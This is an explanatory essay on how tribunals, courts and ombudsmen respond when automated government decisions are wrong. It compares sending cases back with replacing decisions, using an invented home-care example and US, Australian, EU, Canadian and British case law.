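# When outside reviewers find an AI decision wrong: sending it back or replacing it

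## What a reviewer can do with a wrong decision

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a visa, a loan or an insurance payment. Some apply a fixed formula, while others use machine learning, where a model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Both kinds make mistakes, and a person affected by one can often take it to an outside reviewer, which is a body independent of the organisation, such as a tribunal, a court, an ombudsman or an industry dispute body. The original decision-maker is the agency or company whose process made the decision, even if no human there looked at the case.

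An outside reviewer who finds a decision wrong can send the case back to the original decision-maker to decide again (lawyers say "remit" or, in the United States, "remand") or replace the decision with their own. Neither step by itself changes the formula or model that caused the mistake, so the same mistake may affect the next person.

### From a form to an official decision

Suppose a public agency pays for home care, and the law entitles each disabled person to the weekly hours they need. The agency estimates that need with a care-hours tool. The claimant fills in a form about washing, dressing, meals and moving around, a formula converts the answers into weekly hours, and the agency sends a letter awarding those hours. One claimant needs 32 hours a week, 12 of them because of seizures at night. The form has no field for these seizures, so the agency awards 20.

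The example is invented, but its steps are typical. A rule or model takes in data, processes them, and produces an output, which then becomes an official decision. Errors can occur at any step.

Data may be false, stale or incomplete. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, described one such case in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025). The Department of Home Affairs had refused a protection visa to a man the Ombudsman calls Mr D, and a tribunal had set the refusal aside and sent his application back. A different division of the tribunal later found that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first division had already dealt with him. The department recorded the finding but not the reason. That entry triggered an automated rule meant for people who had never properly applied for review, and the system unlawfully cancelled his bridging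 visa.

A rule can misstate the law or become outdated when the law changes. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) describes an Australian system that cancelled income support automatically, without anyone considering the job seeker's circumstances, because it had not been updated after the law changed. With a machine-learning model, the fault may be in what its developers chose to predict. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions the use of health costs to estimate health needs, which costs may not reflect well.

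Even a sound rule can produce a wrong output. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, points out that a backdated claim may need to be decided under last year's rules. A system that can run only the current rules will get that claim wrong.

The system's output then becomes an official decision. *Automated decision making* (2025), drafting guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, requires legislation to name a person, usually a minister or senior official, who is ultimately responsible for what the system decides. The law typically treats the system's decision as that person's own, though the person may never have seen it. Mistakes at this step tend to be failures to check. Mr D's lawyer sent Home Affairs the tribunal's decision, but the department still turned down two fresh applications before granting a third, and the family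 went without its only income for over two months.

The care-hours error is hard to classify because the claimant answered every question truthfully and the formula added up the answers correctly, so 20 is the right output for that form. The fault is in the form's design and in the formula behind it, which has no term for seizures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies that narrow questions and fields can lead to a decision based on too little information, without anyone realising that more was needed. The agency will get 20 every time it runs the tool on the same form.

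An explanation of the result wouldn't help the claimant much either. A common kind, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the award would have been 23 hours if the form had listed one more daily task. Huang and Grote argue that such explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They seem even less useful for detecting a missing field, since an explanation that varies only the form's own fields can never include one the form lacks. These problems lower the decision's contestability, the degree to which the person affected can challenge it and have it changed.

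### Who looks again, and at what

People can often complain first to the agency that made the decision, which then conducts an internal review. *A Different Tale of Judicial Power* (Tomlinson and Thomas, 2019) describes the British version, in which a different and often fairly junior official works mostly from the case file. In its figures, which date from between 2015 and 2018, internal reviews of social security decisions took 13 days on average and succeeded 15% of the time, while tribunal appeals took 125 days and succeeded 61% of the time. The gap in success rates isn't a clean measure of who judges better, because the appeals came from people who had already lost an internal review and persisted, and because tribunals draw out evidence that a reviewer working from the file may never see.

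Outside review by a tribunal or court comes in two main kinds. The first is merits review, which the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines as a reconsideration of the facts, law and policy by somebody other than the original decision-maker, in search of the "correct and preferable" decision. That means a decision that is correct in law and, where the law allows several answers, the best of them on the facts. People usually say that the tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that, in practice, the tribunal decides afresh on all the evidence available, including evidence the agency never had, such as a neurologist's letter written after the 20-hour award.

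In judicial review, a court decides whether the decision was lawful. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a public guide for England and Wales, the court will not substitute the decision it thinks correct, and the public body may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. A merits tribunal would decide how many hours of care the claimant needs, whereas a court would consider a question such as whether the agency unlawfully ignored the neurologist's letter. The claimant could win on that point without the judge mentioning the figure of 32 hours.

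According to the Council of Australasian Tribunals' *Tribunals as the Generic Face of Justice*, merits review typically ends with the reviewer changing or replacing the decision, while judicial review typically ends with the court sending the case back.

The High Court of Australia (2019) held that, unless a statute provides otherwise, a merits tribunal exercises the same power as the original decision-maker within the same limits, so it cannot consider anything the agency must not consider. In the care-hours example, the law entitles a person to the hours they need and the tool is only the agency's way of estimating them, so the tribunal can disregard the form. If the law had set the award at whatever the tool produced, the tribunal would have to award 20 hours too, which is the worry about Australia's disability scheme. The Administrative Review Council identified a version of this problem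 in 1999, when it noted that if a decision follows automatically from certain facts, merits review can only address whether those facts occurred.

### The remedies, tried on one claimant

Few reviewers hold every power in this table, but between them the six rows cover most of what could happen to the care-hours claimant.

| Remedy | Who acts next | What the claimant receives | Does the tool change? |
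|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Nobody, unless the claimant can appeal | 20 hours | No |
| Advise | The agency, if it accepts the advice | 20 hours until it does | Only if the advice covers the tool and the agency follows it |
| Send back | The agency | A new decision, possibly 20 again | Only if the agency chooses |
| Send back with directions | The agency, within the reviewer's instructions | A new decision that takes account of the seizures | Usually not |
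| Replace | The agency, which must carry out the award | 32 hours | No |
| Order a change to the tool | The agency's designers | 20 hours until somebody decides the case again | Yes |

A reviewer may confirm a wrong decision. For example, a tribunal may never hear about the seizures, or a court may find an award of 20 hours lawful even though it is too low.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on Mr D is an advisory decision, which means the original decision-maker may lawfully decline to follow it. The report made six recommendations. Some concerned only Mr D, and asked the department to apologise and tell him how to claim compensation. Others addressed the cause, and asked the department to review how it records tribunal outcomes, why the correction took so long, and whether its automated process had enough safeguards. The department agreed to all six, but its response on the last point,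 as the Ombudsman printed it, promised a review of "action taken in response to the error" and did not mention safeguards on automation.

Sending the case back cancels the 20-hour award and leaves the claimant waiting for a new one. The care they get in the meantime depends on the scheme. If the court objected that officials had ignored the neurologist's letter, an official can now read the letter, give reasons for preferring the tool's figure, and award 20 hours again. That decision could well be lawful even if it is a poor one.

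In a milder form of sending back, the reviewer keeps the case. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure* (2025) describes how this works at Australia's general federal merits tribunal. In many kinds of case, the tribunal can ask the agency partway through a review to reconsider its decision. The agency must then confirm the decision, vary it or make a new one, and the review resumes unless the claimant withdraws. If the agency decided on 20 again, the case would still be before the tribunal, so the claimant would not have to start again.

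Directions are binding instructions attached to a case that the reviewer sends back, and their effect depends largely on how specific they are. "Reconsider, taking the seizures into account" tells an official to consider a fact even though the tool has no place to enter it. "Treat night-time seizures as a care need and assess the hours by hand" requires the official to decide the case without the tool. "Award at least 32 hours" effectively replaces the decision. Directions can also settle who decides. The Mental Health Tribunal for Scotland's *Powers of the Court* explains that a court allowing an appeal from that tribunal may send the case back to a panel with none of the original members, or may substitute its own decision if it can properly do so on the facts the tribunal has already found. One reviewer can therefore hold both powers, and the choice between them depends partly on the state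 of the evidence.

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) is a useful model for replacing decisions because it spells out the legal effect of a replacement. The tribunal can affirm a decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it either substitutes a new one or sends the matter back "in accordance with any orders or recommendations". A substituted decision counts as the agency's own for almost all purposes and, unless the tribunal orders otherwise, takes effect from the date of the original.

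Backdating matters because reviews can take months. Cases at the tribunal's predecessor took 38 weeks on average in 2023–24, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. A claimant who waited that long while short 12 hours a week would have missed 456 hours of care. A backdated award might repay a family that had bought the care privately, but it can't provide care the claimant went without. The agency also still has to put the award into effect, which probably means entering 32 hours into the same computer system that produced the figure of 20. This step can go wrong, as it did for Mr D, whose troubles began with a badly recorded tribunal outcome.

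The Act's list does not include an order to change the tool, because every option on it concerns only the decision under review. If a reviewer could order a change, the agency's staff would have to add a field for seizures, decide how many hours to allow for a given pattern of seizures, and test the result. The claimant would get no extra hours until somebody decided the case again, and even then a badly chosen weight might produce 26 hours.

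### One person's award, or the thing that produced it

Replacing the award with 32 hours is a case correction, which fixes the decision about one person. Adding the missing field is a source correction, which changes the data, rule, model or procedure that produced the error so that it does not recur. Sometimes one change does both. If the agency had mistyped the claimant's date of birth, correcting the record would fix this award and the next one. But replacing this award leaves the field missing from the form, so the claimant may face the same form at next year's reassessment, and every other claimant with seizures at night is still getting too little.

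Australian merits review has long aimed to improve agencies' original decisions as well as correct individual ones. The Administrative Review Council listed better original decisions as a long-term objective, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a tribunal decision as independent expert feedback to the agency. This feedback is not an order to change how the agency makes decisions. The 2024 Act provides for "guidance decisions" on significant issues, which most tribunal members must have regard to in similar cases, but this duty does not extend to whoever maintains the agency's form.

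Huang and Grote separate contesting an individual decision from justifying the use of a model across a whole population. They argue that the person affected has to find the error in an individual decision, while developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable. That division seems fair in the care-hours case. The claimant can prove that the seizures happen, which is all they would need to prove to get their 32 hours. It would be a lot to ask them to prove that the form fails everybody with the same condition.

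People disagree about what should normally happen when an outside reviewer finds an automated decision wrong. Some would send the case back to the original decision-maker to decide again, under directions where necessary. Others would let the reviewer replace the decision whenever the evidence is good enough. A third group would have the original decision-maker fix the rule or model before anyone decides the case again.

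## The case for sending the decision back

The best-developed argument for sending a decision back comes from American administrative law. Under the ordinary remand rule, a federal court that finds a mistake in an agency's decision usually returns the matter to the agency, even when the judges think they can see the right answer. None of the leading cases involves a computer, but much of their reasoning about who should decide again after a mistake also applies to automated decisions.

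### An order stands or falls on its own reasons

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had to approve a utility company's reorganisation. While it was considering successive plans, the company's managers openly bought preferred shares at a fair price. The latest plan would have turned these shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC made the managers surrender them for what they had paid plus 4% interest, reasoning that courts had long held trustees to such a standard.

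The Court found that no such judge-made rule covered company managers. By then the SEC was arguing, more persuasively, that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganisation and that it knew from experience how much power this gave them. The Court accepted that the SEC might have banned the purchases for that reason. But the SEC had not given that reason when it made the order. A court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on, so the Court sent the case back.

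Appeal courts are less strict with lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that an appeal court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. In its 1943 opinion, the Supreme Court justified the difference by comparing an agency to a jury. An appeal court cannot find a fact that only a jury may find, and it likewise cannot make a policy judgment that Congress gave to an agency.

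Justice Black dissented with two colleagues, partly because the SEC could reword its opinion and do the same thing again. The SEC did reach the same result, in a new order that explained at length how managers could use their position to influence share prices and the terms of a reorganisation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. Defenders of the rule would say that the second order was better, even though the managers lost again, because it committed the SEC to reasons that judges could check and other companies could plan around. It is harder to say whether this justified four more years of litigation.

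### Three asylum cases

The modern rule comes from three asylum cases, each about a different kind of question. In all three, the Board of Immigration Appeals, an appeal body inside the US Department of Justice, had refused asylum.

The first case concerned a question of fact. Fredy Orlando Ventura said that guerrillas in Guatemala had threatened him because of what they took to be his politics. The Board did not accept that the motive was political, so it never considered whether Guatemala had since become safe. An appeal court disagreed about the motive. It then decided the question of safety in Ventura's favour, although both sides had asked it to send that question back. In *INS v. Ventura*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2002) reversed, because a court should return such questions to the agency "except in rare circumstances". The main evidence about safety was an ambiguous State Department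 report, by then five years old. The Supreme Court thought that the Board could hear newer evidence and apply its expertise, and a court could then check whether the result was lawful.

The care-hours case could raise the same problem. Suppose a court held that the agency had wrongly ignored the night-time seizures. Nobody at the agency would yet have considered whether an alarm could safely replace some of the night-time care. Under *Ventura*, the court would send that question back to the agency.

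The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales, Attorney General v. Thomas et al* (2006) applied the rule to the question of whether facts fit a legal category. A white South African family feared persecution because they were related to "Boss Ronnie", a foreman who allegedly mistreated black workers. An appeal court held that a family can be a "particular social group", a category protected by asylum law, and that this family qualified. The Supreme Court sent back the question of whether this family qualified because the Board had not yet considered it.

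In *Negusie v. Holder* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court sent a question of law back to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Eritrea had forced Daniel Negusie to work as a prison guard, and American law denies asylum to anyone who assisted in persecution. The Board thought an earlier Supreme Court decision required it to ignore coercion. The Court held that the earlier decision concerned a different statute and that the statute in Negusie's case was ambiguous, and it left the Board to interpret that statute first. Justice Scalia, concurring, agreed to send the case back only because he thought the Board was free to give the same answer again.

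*Negusie* relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, so they have much less reason to send a pure question of law back to the agency. The reasons for sending back questions of fact and judgment seem largely unaffected.

### Why the agency should decide again

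A court that makes a judgment the legislature gave to an agency overrides the legislature's choice. Walker and Saywell (2021), in *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, treat this as the traditional foundation of the rule that courts should send decisions back. The strength of this argument depends on whom the legislature chose to decide. Australia's general tribunal, for example, does what Parliament intended when it replaces a decision. Walker and Saywell accept a similar exception for the US Tax Court, which can try some tax disputes afresh. They also think a court need not send a case back if the mistake plainly made no difference, the agency has no power to act, or the government asks the court to decide.

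Agencies also tend to know more than appeal courts. An agency may have decided thousands of similar cases and can gather new evidence, while an appeal court generally has to work from the existing record. But an agency's expertise varies by question. Walker has elsewhere doubted immigration officials' expertise in interpreting statutes, and an agency whose form omits seizures has not shown much expertise in them.

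A single agency can apply one rule across the country, while a dozen appeal courts might produce several. Walker and Saywell quote Judge Calabresi, who sent back a 2006 case about frivolous asylum claims because the Board would see such claims long before any court did and could develop a standard for them. A known standard is especially useful to people without lawyers. But a single agency doesn't guarantee consistency. Immigration judges' results vary so much that one well-known study called the system "refugee roulette". Sending a case back makes decisions more consistent only if the agency responds with a rule that its staff must follow.

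Sending decisions back may also lead an agency to train its staff better and write clearer guidance, because it must redo its bad decisions. It has less reason to avoid mistakes if it knows that a court will fix them. Walker and a tax scholar first made this argument about the US tax authority. It is a prediction about how agencies will behave, and it assumes that redoing a decision is a burden for the agency.

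### One case or the whole system

Walker and Saywell argue that the remand rule, usually seen as deference to the agency, can give courts more influence. When they wrote, federal appeal courts were deciding about 5,000 immigration cases a year, while the immigration courts and the Board were issuing nearly 300,000 final decisions. A court that grants relief itself changes one of those decisions, but if it sends the case back, the Board may respond with a precedent that immigration judges must follow in all the others.

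This happened in *Jian Hui Shao* (2006). An appeal court asked the Board when having two children in apparent breach of China's family-planning policies could by itself support an asylum claim. It requested a prompt answer because so many similar claims were arriving. Within eight months the Board issued a precedent on when such parents could qualify. The applicant lost, after waiting while the Board wrote a rule that would help other people.

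The contrast between one case and the whole system is slightly overstated, because a published court ruling is also a precedent. In *Ventura*, the Supreme Court objected to the appeal court creating one. The argument is probably stronger against tribunals, whose findings about one person's circumstances usually bind nobody else. Walker and Saywell also report interviews with officials at a dozen agencies, who said they discussed returned cases at meetings and responded with guidance and training. Most of these officials ran the appeal programmes they described, so they had some reason to present them as responsive.

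Walker and Saywell don't expect the wider effect to follow automatically. They list thirteen tools that a court can use when it sends a case back. Ten of them would carry over to the care-hours case roughly as follows.

| What the court does | In the care-hours case |
|---|---|
| Asks for notice of the outcome | The court learns how many hours the agency awarded |
| Keeps jurisdiction | If the agency refuses again, the case returns to judges who already know about the seizures |
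| Sets a deadline | The agency must decide within, say, 28 days |
| States a hypothetical answer | The judges remark that the neurologist's letter, if accurate, would support about 32 hours |
| Lists the issues to decide | The agency must say whether seizures count as a care need and how it measures them |
| Obtains a concession | The agency's lawyer accepts that the form cannot record seizures |
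| Suggests a different decision-maker | Somebody new reads the letter |
| Asks for a precedent | The agency settles how all its assessors should treat night-time seizures |
| Grants interim relief | The claimant gets extra hours until the new decision |
| Leaves the original decision in force | The claimant keeps the 20 hours in the meantime |

The other three tools bypass the officials and raise the problem with the head of the agency, the White House or Congress. Several of the thirteen tools are weaker than directions. For example, an agency that reads the judges' hypothetical answer can still disagree with it, but will probably have to explain why.

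### When a computer made the decision

*Chenery* fits automated decisions well. If the only reason in the decision letter is that the form produced 20 hours, the agency's lawyers should not be able to defend that figure in court with a medical argument that no official made at the time. *Ventura* may fit even better, because the agency may have decided the case without a human considering any part of it. Sending the case back could get the claimant a first human decision, but not if the agency just runs the same form through the same tool again.

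The agency, or its contractor, also controls the tool. A court sees only one form and one result, while the agency can inspect the formula, change an answer and run it again, or search its files for other claimants whose doctors mention seizures. If the formula is at fault, only the agency or its contractor can repair it. This is a strong reason to involve the agency, but it doesn't show that the claimant should have to wait for the repair, because a reviewer can work out that this person needs 32 hours without access to the formula.

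The claimant has a better reason to wait when a decision about one person affects others. Suppose a housing authority uses a score to rank people on a waiting list. If a reviewer moves one applicant from 40th place to 5th, 35 others each drop a place, and the reviewer can't know whether the tool scored some of them wrongly too. A fixed budget creates the same problem. The problem doesn't arise in the care-hours scheme, because one person's award doesn't reduce anyone else's.

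The incentive argument is weaker for AI decisions because rerunning a formula takes almost no work, whereas rehearing an asylum case takes up a judge's time. A returned case will burden an agency only if its staff have to assess the claimant by hand or find out why the tool failed.

### Delay, and a new reason for the same refusal

Negusie's case shows how badly a return can go. The Supreme Court sent it back in March 2009, and the Board did not answer until June 2018. It recognised a narrow exception for people who had acted under duress but found that Negusie did not meet it. In 2020 the Attorney General, who can take over the Board's cases, ruled that there was no exception at all. The next Attorney General took the case over again in 2021 but never decided it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Matter of Negusie* (2025) restored the 2020 ruling. After more than sixteen years, the agency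 was back to its original answer. Negusie did have protection from removal to Eritrea, where he was likely to face torture, but it was temporary.

Most returned cases move faster than that. Walker and Saywell traced 213 immigration cases that appeal courts had sent back between 2002 and 2012, and found that they took an average of 2.2 years, with a median of 1.6. A claimant who objects to the return may have little recourse. The Environmental Forum's *The Shadow Rule* (2025) describes a judge-made rule that usually allows only the agency to appeal when a federal trial court sends a case back, so everyone else has to wait for the new decision.

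A deadline is the obvious remedy. In three of the 213 cases the court set one or urged speed, and all three finished within a year. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. In one of the three, the court allowed 49 days, and the Board took 125 without mentioning the deadline. The same court later called the decision timely. A deadline would be more convincing if missing it had a consequence, such as the claimant receiving 32 hours from the day the agency misses it.

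Keeping jurisdiction did not obviously speed cases up. Walker and Saywell know of five cases in which judges kept it. These took 913 days on average, compared with 807 for the whole group. One exceptionally long case explains the difference, and courts may well keep jurisdiction over the hardest cases.

A quick response doesn't help if the agency gives a new reason for the same refusal, as the SEC eventually did in *Chenery*. Agencies refused outright in only about a fifth of the 213 cases sent back, and the law puts some limits on giving new reasons. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeal court, applied a Supreme Court distinction between explaining the original reasons more fully and taking new action. An agency that takes new action has to follow the full procedure for it. For the care-hours claimant, that would presumably include a chance to answer the new reason.

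Courts can also rule out bad reasons in advance. In *Sandoval v. Holder* (2011), the government's lawyer conceded that the statute would not apply to an eight-year-old whose parents had given her a false birth certificate and told her to say she was a citizen. After the court sent the case back, the government joined the applicant's request for relief and the Board granted it. Directions from the court rule out bad reasons more reliably than a concession does, because they don't depend on what a lawyer is willing to concede.

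Sending the case to a different decision-maker is another safeguard. Courts suggested or ordered a new immigration judge in six of the cases that Walker and Saywell studied, and the applicant won five of them. Courts probably ask for a new judge when they think the first decision was especially poor, so these applicants may have had unusually strong claims. With an automated decision, the new decision-maker has to be a person with authority to depart from the tool's figure.

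In published immigration decisions from 2002 to 2012, appeal courts declined to follow the rule about one time in five. One court compared repeated returns to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow never reaches its target. In *Yusupov v. Attorney General* (2011), the judges refused to send the question back again after the Board had twice failed to support its finding that two men were a danger to national security and the government had admitted that it had no further evidence. An outside reviewer could make it a general policy to return a case once, with a deadline, and replace the decision if the agency fails a second time.

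## The case for letting the reviewer replace the decision

In most kinds of case, an Australian merits tribunal can replace an agency's wrong decision on first review, without giving the agency a second chance to get it right. This power is a large part of why Australia has such tribunals.

In 1971 a government committee under John Kerr reported on how Australians could challenge official decisions. Courts would generally consider only whether a decision was lawful, but the person complaining usually thought it was wrong. The committee recommended a general tribunal that could reconsider the merits of decisions. Parliament passed an Act to create one in 1975, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal opened the following year. The Administrative Review Tribunal took over its work in October 2024.

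### The correct or preferable decision

The tribunal's basic test comes from *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*, which the Federal Court of Australia decided in May 1979. The minister had ordered Drake's deportation after a drug conviction, and the tribunal upheld the order after asking, in effect, whether it followed government policy. Two of the judges said the tribunal should instead have decided for itself whether the decision to deport Drake was "the correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal", whatever material the minister had seen. The court could rule only on questions of law, so it sent the case back to the tribunal.

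In Australia, a tribunal that replaces an agency's decision doesn't override Parliament's choice of who should decide. Donnelly (2024) describes the tribunal as part of one continuous administrative process, in which it looks at the whole matter afresh. On this view, Parliament chose the tribunal to make the final decision after the agency makes the initial one.

Section 105 of the tribunal's 2024 Act (Federal Register of Legislation) lets it affirm, vary, replace or send back a decision. The section sets no preference between replacing a decision and sending it back. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's guide, *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, matches these powers to section 43 of the old tribunal's Act, so they have a long history.

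Other sections make a replacement hard to undo. Under section 107, a decision normally takes effect when the tribunal gives it to the parties. Section 108 prevents anyone from applying to the tribunal for another review of a replacement decision, although some social security cases get a second review. The agency can't simply decide the case again, but a party can still appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law or ask the tribunal's president to refer the case to a more senior panel.

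### What the claimant gains

Finality means that once the care-hours claimant proves a need for 32 hours, the dispute is over. But mistakes are final too, so if the tribunal misreads the neurologist's letter and awards 26 hours, the claimant may have no legal error to appeal and may have to wait for the next reassessment.

Replacing the decision also avoids the wait for a second one, which usually lasted more than a year in the returned American immigration cases. Some of that time isn't really saved, because somebody still has to work out weekly hours from the neurologist's letter, and this may lengthen the tribunal's own hearing. The saving is real in simple cases. Section 106 lets the Australian tribunal find wholly for an applicant without a hearing if the agency has chosen not to take part and the papers are good enough.

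The reviewer's independence is probably the more important advantage. The agency has to pay for the extra 12 hours, and if it accepts that its form missed the seizures, it could have to look again at other people's awards. Even honest officials can find the agency's first answer more convincing than an outsider would.

A merits tribunal doesn't stop an agency from changing its reasons. The tribunal decides on the material in front of it, so the agency could argue for the first time at the hearing that an alarm could replace a night carer. Under *Chenery*, an American court wouldn't consider that argument, at least until the agency had made a new decision. The Australian claimant may therefore refute the original reason and still lose. However, they can answer the new reason at the same hearing, before somebody with no stake in the result, and the agency doesn't get to decide again afterwards.

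### When an agency ignores the court

Alekszij Torubarov, a Russian businessman who had belonged to an opposition party, asked Hungary for asylum in December 2013. The immigration office refused. In 2015 a court in Pécs annulled the refusal because the office had ignored some of the facts and assessed the rest in a biased way. The court gave detailed guidance for the new decision. The office refused again in 2016, adding that another agency considered Torubarov's presence contrary to national security. The court read that agency's classified statement and found that it supported his claim. It annulled the second refusal too, and found that he had reason to fear persecution in Russia. In May 2017 the office dropped the security argument and refused him a third time.

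A law of September 2015 had removed the Hungarian court's power to grant asylum itself, so it could only annul the third refusal and wait for a fourth. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether European Union law allowed it to do more. In *Alekszij Torubarov v Bevándorlási és Menekültügyi Hivatal* (2019), the Court of Justice answered that a court must substitute its own decision if it has fully examined the current facts and law and found that the applicant qualifies for protection, and the agency has then refused again without pointing to new facts or law that call for another assessment. If national law forbids the substitution, the court must disregard that law.

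Hungary argued that a court could tell the office what to examine and how to read the law, but could not bind it to a result. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this, partly because a right to go to court means little if an agency can ignore the judgment. It also pointed out that a person who meets the conditions for asylum is entitled to it, so the office had no discretion for the court to take over. The same reasoning could apply to a scheme that entitles people to the care hours they need.

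The ruling doesn't give every court a general power to replace asylum decisions. Countries may still send a case back after a first annulment, provided the new decision comes quickly and follows the court's assessment. Torubarov had to win twice before he could benefit, and by the time of the ruling he had waited more than five and a half years.

### When only one answer is possible

Canadian courts can replace a decision even when the decision-maker has not defied them. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. The official in charge of citizenship cancelled his certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exception did not apply to children whose parents lacked diplomatic immunity. Vavilov's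 parents had no such immunity, so he was a citizen, and the court saw no point in sending the case back.

*Vavilov* keeps sending the case back as the usual remedy, but paragraph 142 allows a court not to do so where it would frustrate the "timely and effective resolution" of the case in a way that no legislature could have intended. The two main examples are an "endless merry-go-round" of reviews and reconsiderations, and a case in which "a particular outcome is inevitable" and sending it back would serve no useful purpose. A court may also consider delay, fairness, urgency, the type of scheme, the cost to the parties and the public, and whether the original decision-maker had a genuine opportunity to deal with the issue.

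Courts have used the exception often. Glover Berger, in *Remedies for Unreasonable Administrative Action After Vavilov*, found that in the next five years the Supreme Court sent a case back only once after holding a decision unreasonable. This is weaker evidence about ordinary benefit claims than it seems, because most of the cases it did not send back were about the meaning of a statute or had become moot. Lower court cases are closer parallels. Some lower courts have considered the person's age, health and experience of the process, and how much the benefit matters to them. Murray's examples in *Remedial Discretion in the Vavilov Era and the Theoretical Foundations of Judicial Review* include a court awarding disability benefits directly.

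Murray also describes a useful option between sending a decision back and replacing it. In *Meneen v. Tallcree First Nation* (2025), the Federal Court sent back a decision about a man who had lost his office and listed what the original decision-maker had to consider in making a new one. If the new decision took more than four months, the man would return to office immediately, so the decision-maker could not benefit from delay.

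How often judges find an outcome "inevitable" depends partly on how confident they are. In *Pepa* (2025), a woman's visa had expired while she waited for a hearing. The Supreme Court held that she could still appeal against her removal from Canada, because the statute had only one reasonable reading. Three judges wanted the court to show more restraint in choosing a remedy, and Glover Berger thinks the majority found a single reading too easily. Inevitability is a safer test when it rests on undisputed facts, such as a medical report that the agency accepts.

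Britain has a narrower rule for judicial review in the Upper Tribunal, which mainly hears appeals from other tribunals. Section 17 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, which supplements its power to make *Quashing orders under section 15(1)*, allows the Upper Tribunal to substitute its own decision only if:

- a court or tribunal made the decision under review;
- the Upper Tribunal quashed it for an error of law; and
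- without the error, the court or tribunal could have reached only one decision.

The care-hours claimant would not meet the first condition, because an agency made the award. The Upper Tribunal could send the case back and direct the agency to decide in accordance with the tribunal's findings, but it could not award 32 hours itself, even if no other figure were possible.

The Upper Tribunal has more freedom when it hears an appeal from the tribunal below. It can then make its own findings of fact and "re-make" the decision, according to Legal Action Group's *Forms of decision*, a chapter for British practitioners. The Upper Tribunal usually re-makes the decision in immigration appeals, while the separate Employment Appeal Tribunal usually sends cases back unless only one result is possible.

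Some judges dislike the employment rule. In *Burrell v Micheldever Tyre Services Ltd* (2014), reprinted in Employment Cases Update, a tyre fitter who was the only black employee at his branch complained of racial abuse, and his employer then moved him elsewhere. An employment tribunal decided that the move was victimisation, but it wrongly treated the employer's motive as irrelevant. The appeal tribunal corrected this legal error and then decided for itself that the complaint had played no part in the move. The Court of Appeal sent the case back, "not without regret", because a tribunal that applied the law properly might still have found for the employee. It quoted an earlier judge who called repeated returns "Ping Pong" and thought them a last resort. In this case, though, the appeal tribunal's replacement decision had overturned the employee's win, and sending the case back gave him another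 chance to succeed.

### Evidence that the agency had no good reason to reject

The closest American equivalent to the care-hours case is a claim for disability benefits. The Social Security Act allows a federal court to reverse a refusal "with or without remanding the cause for a rehearing", so Congress foresaw that judges would sometimes decide a claim themselves. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, bases its "credit-as-true" rule on this power, though not every federal appeal court follows that rule.

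Under *Garrison v. Colvin* (2014), courts in the Ninth Circuit can order the agency to pay benefits, rather than send the case back, when three conditions hold. The record must be complete, so that further proceedings would serve no useful purpose. The agency must have failed to give a legally sufficient reason for rejecting some evidence, such as the claimant's testimony or a doctor's opinion. And if the court treats that evidence as true, the agency would have to find the claimant disabled. Even then, the court can send the case back if the record as a whole leaves serious doubt that the person is disabled.

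The rule is partly about fairness. An agency with a good reason for disbelieving a doctor should have given it the first time. In *Benecke v. Barnhart* (2004), the same court said that another hearing would create a system of "heads we win; tails, let's play again". The "serious doubt" exception matters because a court could otherwise award benefits to somebody who isn't disabled just because an official wrote a poor explanation.

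Suppose the agency saw the neurologist's letter and had no good reason to reject it, and the court applies this rule. If the letter says the claimant needs a carer for 12 hours a week because of the seizures, the court can add 12 to 20 and order 32 hours. If it says only that the claimant needs "substantial" help at night, the court can't work out a number of hours even if it accepts the letter as true, so it has to send the case back.

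### Policy and ordinary facts

This seems to clash with *Chenery*, under which a court may not supply reasons for an agency. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, argue that judges have applied the case too broadly. They wrote about the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which sends most of its cases back, usually for fuller reasons, and they doubt that this helps veterans much. The 1947 *Chenery* opinion protects "the domain which Congress has set aside exclusively for the administrative agency". Ridgway and Ames think this domain includes policy choices and the general facts and predictions behind them, but not ordinary facts about one person, which courts have long been able to correct when an agency gets them clearly wrong.

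They illustrate the difference with pollution. If scientists disagree about how much of a chemical is safe, the Environmental Protection Agency's choice of a limit is policy, and a court should not choose another. But whether a particular factory exceeded the limit is a fact about that factory, which a court can settle from the evidence, including evidence the agency didn't mention in its decision.

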